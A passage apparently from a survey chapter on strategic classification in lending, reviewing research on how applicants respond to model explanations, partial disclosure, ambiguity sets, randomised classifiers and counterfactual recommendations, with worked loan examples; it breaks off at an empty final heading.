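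Even when people can see a model in full, how they will respond is uncertain. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) gave 100 Americans a true and complete chart of the weights in a simple college admissions model. Acting on behalf of a relative, participants had 10 hours to divide between features such as a CV and a cover letter. Each of the first four hours on a feature raised it by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and any further hour by 1.

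When the weights were similar, 21 of 27 people found the best way to divide their time between two features, and 14 of 25 found it for four. When the weights differed, 5 of 24 found it for two features and 1 of 24 for four. On average, people spent 2.1 hours too little on the most important feature when there were two features and 4.1 hours too little when there were four. With four features of unequal weight, 18 of the 24 people spent time on the least important one, where any time was wasted.

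Ebrahimi and colleagues explain this by supposing that people see large weights as smaller than they are and small weights as larger. They borrow a formula from the psychology of risk,

p(z) = exp(−(−ln z)^γ)

where γ = 1 means no distortion and lower values mean more. The answers with two unequal features imply a γ of at most 0.64. At that value, a weight of 0.8 on the first of two features would seem to be 0.68. In effect, such people respond to a surrogate in their own heads. Vo and colleagues' condition applies to it as it would to a surrogate from the bank, so even full disclosure can lead people to pay for changes that aren't worth it.

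In Ebrahimi and colleagues' theory, people with distorted views may stop short of the decision boundary or go further than they need to. Others do nothing, because they wrongly think that they will pass anyway or that passing is out of reach. The decision-maker can lose from these mistakes if the people who stop short are mostly good candidates, even though people who misread a rule are worse at gaming it. In one of their numerical examples, the firm does worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants, even though it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule. Some of the errors in the experiment may have other causes, since participants were advising an imaginary relative and had one attempt with no feedback.

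Other experiments test parts of the problem. In Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players chose plants to feed imaginary aliens over several rounds, and those given counterfactual explanations did better than those given none. In a later study with the same game, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), players learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen to be plausible. Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags's *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation* scored players for trustworthiness in a game about lending and repaying trust. Groups that knew how the score worked became more trusting and trustworthy than those that did not, but they also treated people with low scores more harshly. A field experiment in Kenya involved real incentives to change behaviour, but it disclosed the rule itself rather than an approximation.

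People also respond to what they believe about a model. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports that users in an online music experiment changed their behaviour when they thought this would get them better recommendations. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that when people learned of scores that were wrong, their behaviour moved towards the scores, which none of the four assumptions predicts. An applicant who hears that she is a poor risk might become one without weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

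No published experiment appears to have given some people a full model, others an approximation and others nothing, and then let them make changes at their own expense. Whether an approximation changes behaviour differently from the full model is therefore mostly untested. A bank has to choose its assumption according to what it is checking. To check for harm to applicants, it should assume that they believe the explanation, since overstated gains do the most harm to people who believe them. To check for gaming, it should assume that some applicants can exploit even a rough approximation, as the people editing hotel reviews did. A safety margin is harder to set, because a trusting applicant will stop at the 20% the bank recommends, while a wary one may add her own margin and cut more than she needs to.

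## Choosing how much of the model to reveal

A bank can decide how much to put in an explanation even if it cannot predict how applicants will read it. Partial disclosure means releasing some true information about a model while withholding the rest. The bank might publish clear-cut cases and leave out the close ones, or name several models and say only that it uses one of them. Either way, it hopes that applicants will learn roughly what it looks for but stay too unsure of the details to find faking an improvement worthwhile.

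### Withholding examples near the decision boundary

Yan and Zhang consider an organisation that explains its model by publishing examples, such as past applications with names removed and decisions attached. They assume applicants know what type of model the organisation uses, so an applicant can rule out every model of that type that would have decided any of the examples differently. The fewer models that remain, the better she can predict her own result. Examples close to the decision boundary are the most useful to anyone gaming the model, because they show where the boundary runs.

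An applicant deciding whether to change her features from x to x′ compares the share of the remaining models that would approve x′ with the share that would approve x. The difference is her estimate of how much the change would raise her chance of approval. She makes the change only if this rise exceeds her risk threshold, κ, which reflects the cost of the change and her dislike of risk. For someone who weighs only the money, a £400 change that might win a loan worth £900 has a threshold of 400 ÷ 900, or about 0.44.

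Boundary certainty is the largest rise that anyone could expect from crossing the real boundary:

boundary certainty = largest value of (share of remaining models that approve x′ − share that approve x)

where x and x′ lie on opposite sides of the boundary and less than r apart, r being the furthest that anyone can move. Nobody games the model if boundary certainty is no higher than κ. Yan and Zhang's method, margin-distancing, drops every example whose score is within a margin α of the cutoff. The bank looks for the smallest α that brings boundary certainty down to κ, so that it can publish as many examples as possible.

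Suppose the model has one feature, running from 0 to 1, and approves everyone above a cutoff of 0.50. Applicants start out thinking that every cutoff is equally likely. If the highest published refusal is at x₋ and the lowest published approval is at x₊, an applicant between them who moves up from x to x′ expects a rise of

(min(x′, x₊) − x) ÷ (x₊ − x₋)

Suppose a person with a score of 0.48 is considering a change that would raise it to 0.53. If the nearest published refusal and approval are at 0.45 and 0.55, the change raises his chance of approval by 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. If they are at 0.30 and 0.70, it raises his chance by 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125. If the loan is worth £900 to him and the change costs £400, he makes the change in the first case, where the added chance is worth £450, but not in the second, where it is worth about £112.

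In this example, boundary certainty is r divided by the gap between the two published cases, so the gap must be at least r ÷ κ. If people can move by 0.05 and will act on a rise of more than 0.2, the bank must leave a gap of at least 0.25. The required gap grows as faking becomes easier.

Margin-distancing suits features that people can fake more easily than they can improve, because uncertainty about the model deters real improvement as well as gaming. Yan and Zhang don't account for this, since they treat every change as gaming.

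### Why withholding more can fail

Dropping an example leaves more models possible, but it doesn't always make applicants less certain. If most of the newly possible models agree with the real one about a particular change, an applicant considering that change becomes more confident. Yan and Zhang prove that boundary certainty never rises as the margin grows if the model is linear with no constant term, the possible profiles form a sphere around the origin, and applicants think all such models equally likely. Past a certain point, it falls steadily. Under these conditions, the bank can find the right margin by binary search, trying the middle of the range, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating.

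With two features, the result has a simple form:

boundary certainty = arcsin(r/2) ÷ arcsin(α), up to a maximum of 1

If people can move by 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a boundary certainty of 0.5, and raising the margin to 0.5 lowers the certainty to about 0.1.

The general formula gives worse results for models with many features. Suppose people can move by 0.5 and the bank withholds everything within 0.9 of the boundary. Boundary certainty is then 0.23 with two features but 0.81 with a hundred. An applicant may be unsure about each of the hundred weights, but her errors tend to cancel out, so the remaining models still give the same result for most changes. If profiles with a hundred features were spread evenly over the sphere, hardly any would be far enough from the boundary to publish.

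The theorem can also fail if any of its conditions is not met. Yan and Zhang construct a two-feature case with only five possible profiles, in which withholding one of three published examples raises boundary certainty from 0.60 to 0.625. Withholding can also raise certainty if applicants think some models are more likely than others. When some of the possible models have a constant term, boundary certainty may never fall below one third, however much the organisation withholds, so withholding could not deter anyone with a lower threshold. A bank's model would usually have a constant term, its applicants' profiles would not form a sphere, and many applicants would have hunches about what lenders want. The bank therefore has to measure boundary certainty on its own model.

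### Tests on credit data

Yan and Zhang trained a linear model on records of credit card defaults, leaving out age and marital status because people cannot change them. They chose typical customers as examples, withheld up to 75% of them, starting with those closest to the boundary, and sampled models that fitted the rest. The table shows how much they had to withhold to bring boundary certainty below various targets, and how much they would have withheld using binary search.

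| Furthest possible change (r) | Target for boundary certainty | Smallest share withheld | Share withheld by binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.071 | 15% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 65% | 65% |

When people could not move far, withholding a few examples was enough. Binary search sometimes withheld several times more than necessary because certainty did not fall smoothly, so a bank would do better to start with a small margin and widen it step by step. When people could move further, the last reductions in certainty required withholding many more examples. The figures in the table are for the single most tempting change, but with r at 0.3 and 10% of the examples withheld, the average change across the boundary offered a rise of less than 0.11. A bank that can tolerate a little gaming therefore need not withhold as much.

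The results for neural networks depended on what applicants knew about the training. Using another set of credit records, Yan and Zhang trained 100 networks at a time on the published examples to represent the models that an applicant could not rule out. At first they varied only the random starting point, keeping the bank's other settings. The networks were much alike, and boundary certainty was very high. For a small share of the people near the boundary, most of the networks agreed with the real model. When they also varied settings such as the learning rate and batch size, withholding examples did reduce certainty, and binary search found the right amount to withhold.

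Margin-distancing therefore requires the bank to keep its training settings secret. Yan and Zhang think outsiders are unlikely to know them exactly. That is reasonable for a model the bank builds itself, but less so for one it trains with a supplier's default settings. The tests also used simulated applicants, which initially treated every possible model as equally likely.

### What people near the boundary lose

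The examples the bank withholds would be the most useful to applicants who narrowly missed out, because they show what a slightly better application looks like. If one ethnic group has more members near the boundary than another, it loses more of the examples that resemble its own members. Yan and Zhang plotted the racial make-up of the people near the boundary for two kinds of linear model and found that withholding affected some groups more than others. A bank can make the same comparison before it publishes anything. If most of its applicants are near the boundary, withholding these examples removes most of the explanation.

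Yan and Zhang say that their approach also works with local surrogates, such as the formulas that LIME fits around one person, provided that each has a bounded region in which it reliably reproduces the model. Publishing such a surrogate amounts to publishing the model's decision at every point in the region. The bank would therefore have to make sure that no surrogate's region came within the margin around the boundary. Our applicant, who scored 0.62 against a cutoff of 0.65, would probably get no local explanation at all. (A counterfactual explanation is ruled out altogether, since it names a point on the boundary.)

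Yan and Zhang did not test this extension, and it may underestimate what a surrogate reveals. A list of decisions shows which profiles the bank approves, but a formula also has weights, which an applicant can apply outside the region where the formula is reliable. She might find the boundary that way, or waste money on a change that doesn't work. They leave open how to limit boundary certainty when the bank publishes a global surrogate.

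### Releasing a set of possible models

Cohen and colleagues study partial disclosure, in which the bank releases a set of models that includes the real one. Many ordinary statements do this by ruling models out. If a bank says it ignores collateral, it rules out every model with a weight on collateral, and if it names its five most important features, it rules out every model with a different top five. Applicants all start with the same beliefs and decide how to respond using the probabilities of the remaining models. The bank looks for the statement that makes its decisions most accurate after applicants have responded.

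One of their examples, put in terms of a loan, shows how this can work better than full disclosure. Applicants are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 200, and those at 190 or above are good risks. A loan is worth £1,000 to an applicant, and each point of faked improvement costs £10, so nobody will fake more than 100 points. If the bank has to publish its cutoff, its best choice is 200. Everyone above 100 then moves up to 200 and gets a loan. The bank wrongly approves the people who started between 100 and 190, who are 45% of applicants, so its accuracy is 55%.

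Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff at 200 but says only that it is either 180 or 200, and applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 180. An applicant at 150 pays £300 to reach 180 for a 90% chance of a loan. Going on to 200 would cost another £200 and raise her chance by only 10 percentage points, worth £100, so she stops at 180 and the bank refuses her. An applicant at 195 would pay only £50 for the same increase, so he moves to 200 and gets the loan. Only the good risks end up at 200, so the bank makes no mistakes.

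The bank's perfect accuracy comes at the expense of the 45% of applicants who started between 90 and 180. They spend an average of £450 each to reach a cutoff that the bank never used. The bank's statement was true, but it worked because applicants believed something false and the bank chose not to correct it. Partial disclosure helps here partly because the scale stops at 200. Without that ceiling, the bank could publish a cutoff of 290, which only the good risks would find worth reaching.

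A bank can also publish a range that contains the cutoff instead of the exact figure. In the earlier case, good risks have at least £2,000 in savings, and applicants will top up their balances by as much as £500 to get a loan. Suppose the real cutoff is £2,300. If the bank published it, bad risks with more than £1,800 would top up and get loans. Suppose the bank instead says that the cutoff is between £2,200 and £2,500, and applicants think every figure in that range equally likely. Each extra pound within the range then improves their chances by more than enough to justify its cost, so anyone who tops up goes all the way to £2,500. Only people with £2,000 or more will do that, so the bank makes no mistakes. But if the range is even slightly more than £500 wide, the improvement no longer justifies the cost, so nobody tops up and the bank refuses the good risks with less than £2,300.

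The best statement also depends on which mistakes the bank most wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the exact cutoff turns away the fewest good risks when applicants are measured on a single scale and the cutoff is no lower than the true dividing line between good and bad risks. If an applicant wouldn't find it worthwhile to reach a cutoff she knows, she won't reach it when she is unsure where it is. For avoiding loans to bad risks, saying nothing is never worse than full disclosure, but partial disclosure is sometimes better than both.

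A bank would find it hard to use these results directly, because it would need to know what applicants believe, and they would all need to believe the same thing. Even then, finding the best statement is computationally intractable in general, although Cohen and colleagues give efficient methods for cases where people think all the models are equally likely. European applicants might also object to a list of mostly unused models, since the Court of Justice calls for an account of the procedure the company actually applied.

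### Applicants who want to be sure

In Hikri and Rosenfeld's version, applicants guard against the worst case by making a change only if every model in the released set, called the ambiguity set, would then approve them. In one example, a firm announces that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates have to prepare for both. Those who are already good at both can do so easily, while those who are weak in one may find it too much work and not try.

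The area of positivity is the set of inputs that every model in the ambiguity set would approve. An applicant outside this area moves to its nearest edge if approval is worth the change to her, and otherwise stays where she is. The bank then judges everyone by the real model alone. Adding a model to the set can only shrink the area, so fewer people move. Accuracy improves if the people who stop moving are mostly bad risks.

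Suppose a bank tells applicants that it will look at either savings or card use, but not which. A man who would be refused on both could fake the savings for £300 and the card use for £700, and the loan is worth £900 to him. If he insists on certainty, he has to fake both, which costs more than the loan is worth to him, so he does nothing. If he thinks the two rules are equally likely, as one of Cohen and colleagues' applicants might, he fakes the savings, because a half chance of the loan is worth £450 to him, and he gets the loan if the bank looks at savings. A bank that relies on applicants being cautious would therefore be gamed by those willing to take a chance.

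Hikri and Rosenfeld consider ambiguity about the cutoff, about the weights, and about which of several listed models applies. Uncertainty about the cutoff alone has the same effect as making it harder for applicants to change their features. The other two can do more because, although each linear model has a straight boundary, the area that several of them approve can have corners. The bank can then separate good risks from bad in ways that no single linear model could, even one that nobody gamed.

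They demonstrated this on artificial data with two features, in which the good cases filled a region that had corners. The accuracy figures below take people's responses into account.

| How the model was trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignoring gaming | 62.9% |
| Allowing for gaming, with the model disclosed | 88.4% |
| With an ambiguity set of two models | 94.5% |
| With an ambiguity set of three models | 99.2% |

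The first and last rows use the same real model, so the increase of 36 percentage points came entirely from telling people about two other models that the system never used. Hikri and Rosenfeld designed the data to suit the method, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a bank should expect.

Ambiguity might still make life harder for good applicants. To measure this, Hikri and Rosenfeld use social burden, the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to pay to be sure of it:

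social burden = average, over the good applicants, of the lowest cost of reaching the area of positivity

Adding models to a given set can only raise the burden, since the area shrinks. But a bank that knows it is allowed to use ambiguity can also choose a different real model, perhaps one that is easier to satisfy. In the artificial example, the disclosed model that accounted for gaming imposed a high burden because its boundary had moved away from all applicants, including good ones. The set of three models imposed a much lower burden. On a second artificial dataset, the burden fell as the set grew from a single model, then rose moderately. A regulator that wanted to protect applicants might therefore do better to cap the size of the set than to ban ambiguity.

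The bank's choice of which models to list needs some limit, because a bank with complete freedom could list a model together with its exact opposite. No change could satisfy both, so nobody would try to change. Hikri and Rosenfeld let a regulator restrict the number of models or the width of the ranges. They also require every model in the set to point in broadly the same direction as the real one, so that a change made to satisfy any of them also raises the real score. The two cutoffs in Cohen and colleagues' example would meet that requirement, but people in that example still wasted effort.

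### Ambiguity about employment data

Hikri and Rosenfeld also used survey records of people in Alabama to predict who had a job, drawing 9,000 records for each run. The system published a range for each weight, and the researchers varied how wide the ranges could be. They compared two ways of choosing the ranges. In the first, they trained the model and the ranges together. In the second, they trained a model for full disclosure and then put the widest permitted ranges around its weights.

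Training the two together was no better than adding the ranges afterwards when the permitted ranges were very narrow. As the limit rose, the jointly trained system's accuracy increased and then levelled off, and the system stopped using all the ambiguity it was allowed. The accuracy of the model with ranges added afterwards fell and soon reached 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Social burden was also generally much lower with joint training. It varied a good deal between models of similar accuracy, but was consistently low for the most accurate models.

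For a bank that already has a model, the poor result for ranges added afterwards matters more. The bank set its boundary assuming that good applicants would move up to it, but the ranges, like the hidden savings cutoff, deter them from doing so.

The experiment is a weak guide to how large these effects would be in lending. The simulated people could change any feature at the same rate, including age, marital status and citizenship. A bank's applicants could change only some of their features, so there might be less to gain from ambiguity. The simulated people also all insisted on certainty, and no test with real people has shown how many would.

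### When applicants compare results

All these methods assume that applicants learn only what the bank chooses to publish. But every refused applicant also learns the decision on their own application, and the case of anyone who narrowly missed approval is the kind of example that margin-distancing withholds. If these applicants share their cases with each other, they can rebuild the list the bank withheld.

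*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares hiding a single model with using a randomised classifier. With a randomised classifier, the decision-maker publishes two or more models and the probability of using each, then draws one at random for each decision. Applicants know everything about the rule except which model will be drawn. The best randomised classifier is always at least as accurate as the best single model, because always using the same model is one of the options.

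Randomising works by lowering the value of passing only one model. Suppose an applicant could satisfy either of two models for £500, or both for £1,000, and the loan is worth £900 to him. If the bank always used the same model and he knew which, he would pay the £500. If the bank tosses a coin, £500 buys only a 50% chance of the loan, worth £450, and £1,000 is more than the loan is worth, so he does nothing. If one of the models cost him only £300 to satisfy, he would satisfy that one and the bank would approve him half the time. Someone whom one model already approves may decide that satisfying the other isn't worth the money. Good applicants lose out in the same ways, so the method helps only if the people it discourages are mostly bad risks.

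In tests with decision trees, choosing between two trees by coin toss was more accurate than using the best single tree, by up to 13 percentage points on credit card fraud data, 8 points on loan data and 15 points on house price data. The advantage appeared only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. Using more than two trees added little.

Geary and Gouk then simulated applicants who learned from one another. The applicants knew a list of six candidate trees, one of which the decision-maker used. In one version, the decision-maker released nothing more. In another, it told applicants which subset of the list contained the real tree, choosing the subset as Cohen and colleagues suggest. Applicants applied one after another and reported their results to everyone else. Later applicants updated their beliefs using these reports, 5% of which were wrong.

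At first, hiding a single tree worked at least as well as publishing the random mixture, and much better on the loan and house-price data. On the fraud data, the advantage had disappeared after 100 reports. Accuracy fell to the level expected if everyone had known the tree, below the published mixture's accuracy. The same happened on the other two datasets, although applicants there never became sure which tree it was. Some of the trees behaved so similarly that applicants could respond well without telling them apart. When the decision-maker used a random mixture, accuracy ended within 5 points of the fully disclosed mixture's on every dataset, because no number of reports can reveal the next draw.

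Ambiguity lasted longer when applicants insisted on certainty, moving only where all the models still in the set agreed. They dropped a model once its probability fell below 5%. On the fraud data they eventually identified the real tree, but on the other two datasets they learned nothing, because they never tested a point where the models differed. When one applicant in twenty deliberately tried such a point, the group identified the tree, and hiding it no longer had any advantage. Real applicants might try such a point by accident, for example by applying before they had finished improving their records.

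Secrecy would probably be less fragile for a bank than these results suggest. Six candidates are easier to tell apart than all the models a bank might use, and real applicants don't have a list of candidates. Geary and Gouk also set how hard the model was to game at the level where randomising had the largest advantage over the best single tree. Even so, a campaign or a comparison website could collect far more than 100 results, and the bank would not know when applicants had learned enough. A bank that relies on partial disclosure should work out how accurate its model would be if everyone knew it, and avoid any model whose accuracy would then be unacceptable.

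Randomising can give two applicants with identical records different answers, which many people would think unfair, and someone has to verify that the bank really draws at random. Applicants could also apply again. If the man who faced two £500 models could apply a second time for free, satisfying one model would give him a 75% chance of at least one approval, worth £675, and gaming would pay after all. The bank could prevent this by reusing an applicant's first draw whenever he reapplies, but he would then learn something from a refusal about which model he faced.

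### Releasing a surrogate instead of a set of models

Hikri and Rosenfeld end by asking whether ambiguity would still work if a system used a complex model and shared a simpler proxy for it. A bank that publishes a surrogate explanation does this, but neither Hikri and Rosenfeld nor Geary and Gouk have tested it.

A surrogate does describe a set of possible models if the bank states how wrong the surrogate can be. Suppose the bank guarantees that its linear formula never exceeds the black-box model's score by more than 0.05. Every model that satisfies the guarantee approves anyone whom the formula scores at 0.70 or above, so those scores define the area of positivity. Our applicant would have to cut her card use from 80% to 10% of the limit to be sure of a loan, although the real model would approve her at 20%. A tighter guarantee would save her money but also reveal more about the boundary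 to people who want to game the model.

The guarantee would have to hold for every change applicants could make, and a high R² does not ensure that. The bank would also have to check that changes that raise the formula's score also raise the real one, as Hikri and Rosenfeld require of the models in their sets. The surrogate that gives no weight to the changeable feature B could not be tested this way, because changing B does not affect its score.

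Their method would also need further work. It calculates responses from the straight boundaries of linear models, but a black-box model's approval region can have any shape. The employment results suggest that a bank should choose the model and the surrogate together, whereas most banks would fit the surrogate to a model they already had. That is closer to adding the ranges afterwards, which did badly in the test.

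## Recommending actions instead of describing the model

A bank can avoid the question of how well a surrogate fits by recommending an action instead of describing its model. An action recommendation consists of a change and the score the person would get after making it. The bank would tell the woman with the score of 0.62 that cutting her card use from 80% to 20% of the limit would raise her score to 0.65, enough for the loan. The bank finds the new score by running the altered record through the black-box model, so nothing in the letter is an approximation. A counterfactual explanation that states the new result is one kind of action recommendation. An insurer might instead recommend a change that only lowers a premium.

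### Why a recommendation does no harm

Vo and colleagues assume that people who receive a recommendation either follow it exactly or change nothing. They follow it if

benefit of the recommended score − cost of the change ≥ benefit of the present score

Cutting her card use would cost the woman £600 and get her a loan worth £900 to her, so she would gain £300. If the cut would cost her £1,000, she does nothing and loses nothing. She cannot end up worse off. This follows almost directly from the assumption that she will get the score in the letter, and it holds for useless advice as well as good advice. Vo and colleagues drew recommendations at random in the simulation in which LIME misled 95 people out of 100, and nobody ended up worse off.

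The guarantee holds only while the letter remains accurate. If the bank retrains its model or the woman's income falls before she reapplies, she may spend £600 and still not get the loan. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the decision. If she gets the loan and cannot repay it, she is still better off according to the theory.

Vo and colleagues also prove that recommendations can produce every harmless response that other explanations can. Suppose a published formula leads each applicant to make a change worth making. The bank could instead have sent each applicant a letter recommending that change and stating the real score it would earn, and they would all have accepted. A bank that insists on doing no harm therefore cannot get better responses from LIME than from the best recommendations, whatever it wants people to do.

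The bank has to know which change to recommend to whom, but it sees only people's features. Suppose two women have identical records. The first can cut her card use at a cost of £600, but she has young children and cannot work longer hours. The second would find that cut too expensive, but she could raise her income enough at a cost of £500. Both would get the loan if they could read the full model. The bank cannot tell them apart, so it sends them the same letter, and whichever change it recommends, one of them does nothing.

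Vo and colleagues therefore assume that people with the same features who receive the same explanation respond in the same way, which lets them extend the result to a bank's whole method of explaining. This assumption is weaker than the usual one in the economics of persuasion, that the decision-maker knows exactly how everyone will respond. The decision-maker can make the assumption more realistic by asking people about their circumstances. Vo and colleagues give the example of an insurer that asks customers whether they would rather take a defensive driving course or install a device that monitors their driving. The no-harm result would still hold, under some technical conditions, if a letter listed several changes with a score for each.

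The proof concerns only how people change their features, not whether an explanation helps them to contest a decision.

### Training the model and the recommendations together

Vo and colleagues tested recommendations on the German credit data. They removed age and sex and treated 8 of the remaining 18 features as changeable. They then used a program to generate 10,000 artificial records from the originals, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They compared two ways of choosing recommendations. The first used a fixed formula for counterfactuals that balanced a better score against the size of the change, and retrained only the credit model as people responded. The second trained the model and the recommendations together to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible after people had responded.

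They measured accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of people labelled good risks who really are, and recall is the share of good risks whom the model labels correctly. Joint training reached an F1 of 0.90. The fixed formula reached between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on how heavily it penalised large changes. Everyone followed the fixed counterfactuals, but only 84% followed the jointly trained recommendations. The other 16% lost nothing by ignoring advice that wasn't worth its cost to them, but they got no usable advice either.

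A system can also raise its F1 score by steering people towards profiles whose outcomes are easy to predict, even if this doesn't help more of them get loans. Changes were very easy to make in this test, which helps to explain why so many people complied. The burden of moving a feature across its whole range was only as large as the benefit of one percentage point of predicted probability. Joint training also requires the decision-maker to predict who will follow which advice. In a related test on artificial insurance data, Vo and colleagues learned this by sending partly random recommendations to a million simulated customers, which no bank could do with real ones.

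For a bank worried about gaming, the test's main limitation is that Vo and colleagues simulated who repaid. They fitted a logistic regression to the original data and used it to generate each person's outcome from their new features. Any change that raised this model's estimate therefore made the person a better risk in the simulation, so somebody who found a guarantor only to satisfy the bank counted as no less reliable than somebody who had always had one.

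### Why Yan and Zhang rule counterfactuals out

Yan and Zhang, whose method withholds examples near the decision boundary, call counterfactual explanations a "non-starter" if the aim is to prevent gaming, because a counterfactual lies on that boundary. Once an applicant sees one, every model she still thinks possible rejects her present record and approves the recommended one, so she knows that the change will work. Boundary certainty, their measure of how much a person believes a change could improve their chances, then reaches its maximum of 1.

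Both verdicts rest on the certainty of a recommendation's result. That certainty protects an honest applicant from wasting her money, but it also makes the recommendation ideal for someone who wants to fake an improvement. The verdicts differ because Yan and Zhang treat every change as misreporting, whereas in the German credit test a change in features really altered the chance of repayment.

A single letter can bear out either side. Suppose the bank gains £700 when a borrower repays and loses £1,300 when one defaults. Its expected profit on a loan is then

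£2,000 × (chance of repaying − 0.65)

which explains the cutoff of 0.65. The bank writes to the woman that cutting her card use to 20% and saving £2,000 would raise her score to 0.70. She does both out of her wages. Her monthly bills fall, she has something to fall back on, and her real chance of repaying rises to 0.70. The bank can expect to make £100 from lending to her.

A man with the same record gets the same letter and borrows from his brother to pay down the card and fill the savings account, so his net debt is unchanged. The model gives him 0.70 too, but his real chance of repaying is still 0.62, so the bank can expect to lose £60.

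The bank profits if more than three-eighths of the people who follow the letter really improve, since gaining £100 on each of three people offsets losing £60 on each of five. If it recommended only the smallest sufficient change, to a score of 0.65, it would make nothing on people who improved, so any gaming would lose it money. Whether to send the letter therefore depends on how many people would fake the change, which neither side measured.

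### Choosing recommendations for profit

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, take the optimistic view furthest. They ask which counterfactuals a bank should offer if it wants to make as much money as possible. The bank chooses a set of at most k approved profiles and shows each refused applicant one of them. The limit is there to protect trade secrets, because someone could otherwise pose as many different applicants and work out the whole rule. Leaving out a scaling factor, the bank maximises

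profit = sum over approved profiles x of (share of applicants at x after responding) × (chance of repaying at x − γ)

where γ is the break-even chance of repaying, 0.65 in the example.

The bank recommends to each applicant the profile with the highest chance of repayment among those she would be willing to move to. The woman would accept a letter telling her to cut her card use, which would cost her £600. Suppose she would also accept the one telling her to save £2,000 as well, at a total cost of £800. The bank sends the second letter because it expects to make £100 from it and nothing from the first. Her net gain falls from £300 to £100. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this by arguing that a larger improvement is likely to be better for her in the long run. That may be true, but the bank doesn't tell her that cutting her card use would have been enough.

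Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. A simple procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the profile that raises profit most, until there are k. Because a profile adds less profit when the set already contains more profiles, this procedure always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible profit.

The bank can earn more by choosing its approval rule together with the actions it recommends. The best rule then refuses some people who are already good enough to approve. For example, an applicant with a 0.67 chance of repaying is worth £40 to the bank. If he would respond to a refusal by raising that chance to 0.70, he would be worth £100, so the bank refuses him first. A randomised version of the procedure guarantees about 37% of the greatest possible profit for this joint problem.

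Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested both methods on loans from the lending platform LendingClub and on a set of credit card records. Both were more profitable than giving no explanations, offering the counterfactuals that took the least effort to reach, or choosing a set that as many people as possible would accept. On the card data, where people could not erase overdue payments, choosing only the explanations had little effect, and most people did not improve. Choosing the decision rule as well led many of them to improve. The joint method kept a clear advantage even when applicants often learned of a second, randomly chosen counterfactual and followed whichever suited them better.

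Without further constraints, the chosen set favoured the larger age groups, from 25 to 59, and offered nothing to people over 60. Requiring the set to include profiles from every age group spread the improvement more evenly.

All these profits depend on Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's causal assumption that someone who moves to a new profile repays as often as the people who already had it. They acknowledge that this is likely to fail when something the bank cannot see affects both the features and repayment. Their calculation would give the man who borrowed from his brother a 0.70 probability of repaying. The method could even favor changes that are easy to fake, because more people are willing to make an easy change and the calculation counts them all as improved.

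### When many people follow the advice

Recommendations can make a model less accurate even if everyone who follows them really improves. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) compare a model's error rate before and after refused applicants receive counterfactuals. In their "compliant" case, people who reach a new profile become as likely to repay as others who have it. In their "defiant" case, people's chance of repaying stays the same. They avoid calling the second case gaming because people may follow the advice in good faith and still not become better risks.

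Suppose the bank refuses a man who has a 10% chance of repaying. It will be wrong about him 10% of the time. A counterfactual then takes him just to the decision boundary, where a good model is least certain. If he has really improved, his chance of repaying is now 50%, and the bank is wrong to approve him half the time. If he hasn't, it is wrong 90% of the time. Across all applicants, the error rate rises by

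s × (½ − q) if the changes are real

s × (1 − 2q) if they are not

where s is the share of applicants who are refused and follow the advice, and q is their average chance of repaying beforehand. In an example with two overlapping bell curves, one for good risks and one for bad, the error rate was about 10% without recourse. When every refused person followed the advice, it rose to 31% if they improved and 50% if they did not.

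The result for real improvement holds only if the model is close to the best possible one and the recommendations stop at the boundary. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake count equally, which makes the best cutoff a 50% chance of repaying. With a less accurate model, the error rate is still certain to rise if bad risks make up a large enough majority of the people who follow the advice. The size of the majority needed depends on how far the true chance of repaying at the boundary is from 50%.

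The woman had a 62% chance of repaying, so the bank's refusal was probably a mistake, in that she would have repaid. If she raises that chance to 65% and gets the loan, the chance of a mistake, which would now be a default, falls to 35%. However, lenders seldom count these two mistakes equally.

Lower accuracy also need not reduce profit. A bank earns nothing by correctly refusing a bad risk, and on average it also earns nothing by lending to someone who has reached the break-even point. Its decisions can therefore become less accurate without losing it money, as long as the applicants' improvement is real. Some applicants may still be worse off. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) points out in a plain-language summary that more people will default on average, which hurts them as well as the lender. Recommending a change that goes well past the boundary would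 reduce this risk, but it would require more of applicants.

Fokkema and colleagues tested the theory with ten kinds of model, assuming that all improvement was real and estimating people's new chances of repaying with a separate model. On US census data, the error rate of the neural networks rose from about 16% to between 25% and 38%, depending on the network and the method of finding counterfactuals. On home-equity loans, error rates also rose in most cases. But with one of the methods, the error rate of boosted trees on the census data fell from 15% to 5%. Errors also seemed to fall on another set of credit records, though the estimates were too uncertain to be sure. Only 7% of people in those records were bad risks, and several models did worse than approving everybody. A bank can't assume that the theory describes its own model without running the same test.

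A lender that expects people to follow its advice can compensate by making approval harder. In the simplest version, everyone within a certain distance of the boundary will move to it, so the lender shifts the boundary by that distance and approves the same people as before. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the changes don't make applicants better risks, the lowest achievable error rate is the same with and without recourse. Applicants who would have got the loan straight away must now make a pointless change first. If the changes do make some applicants better risks, the same people get loans but the error rate falls.

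### What people did with a recommendation

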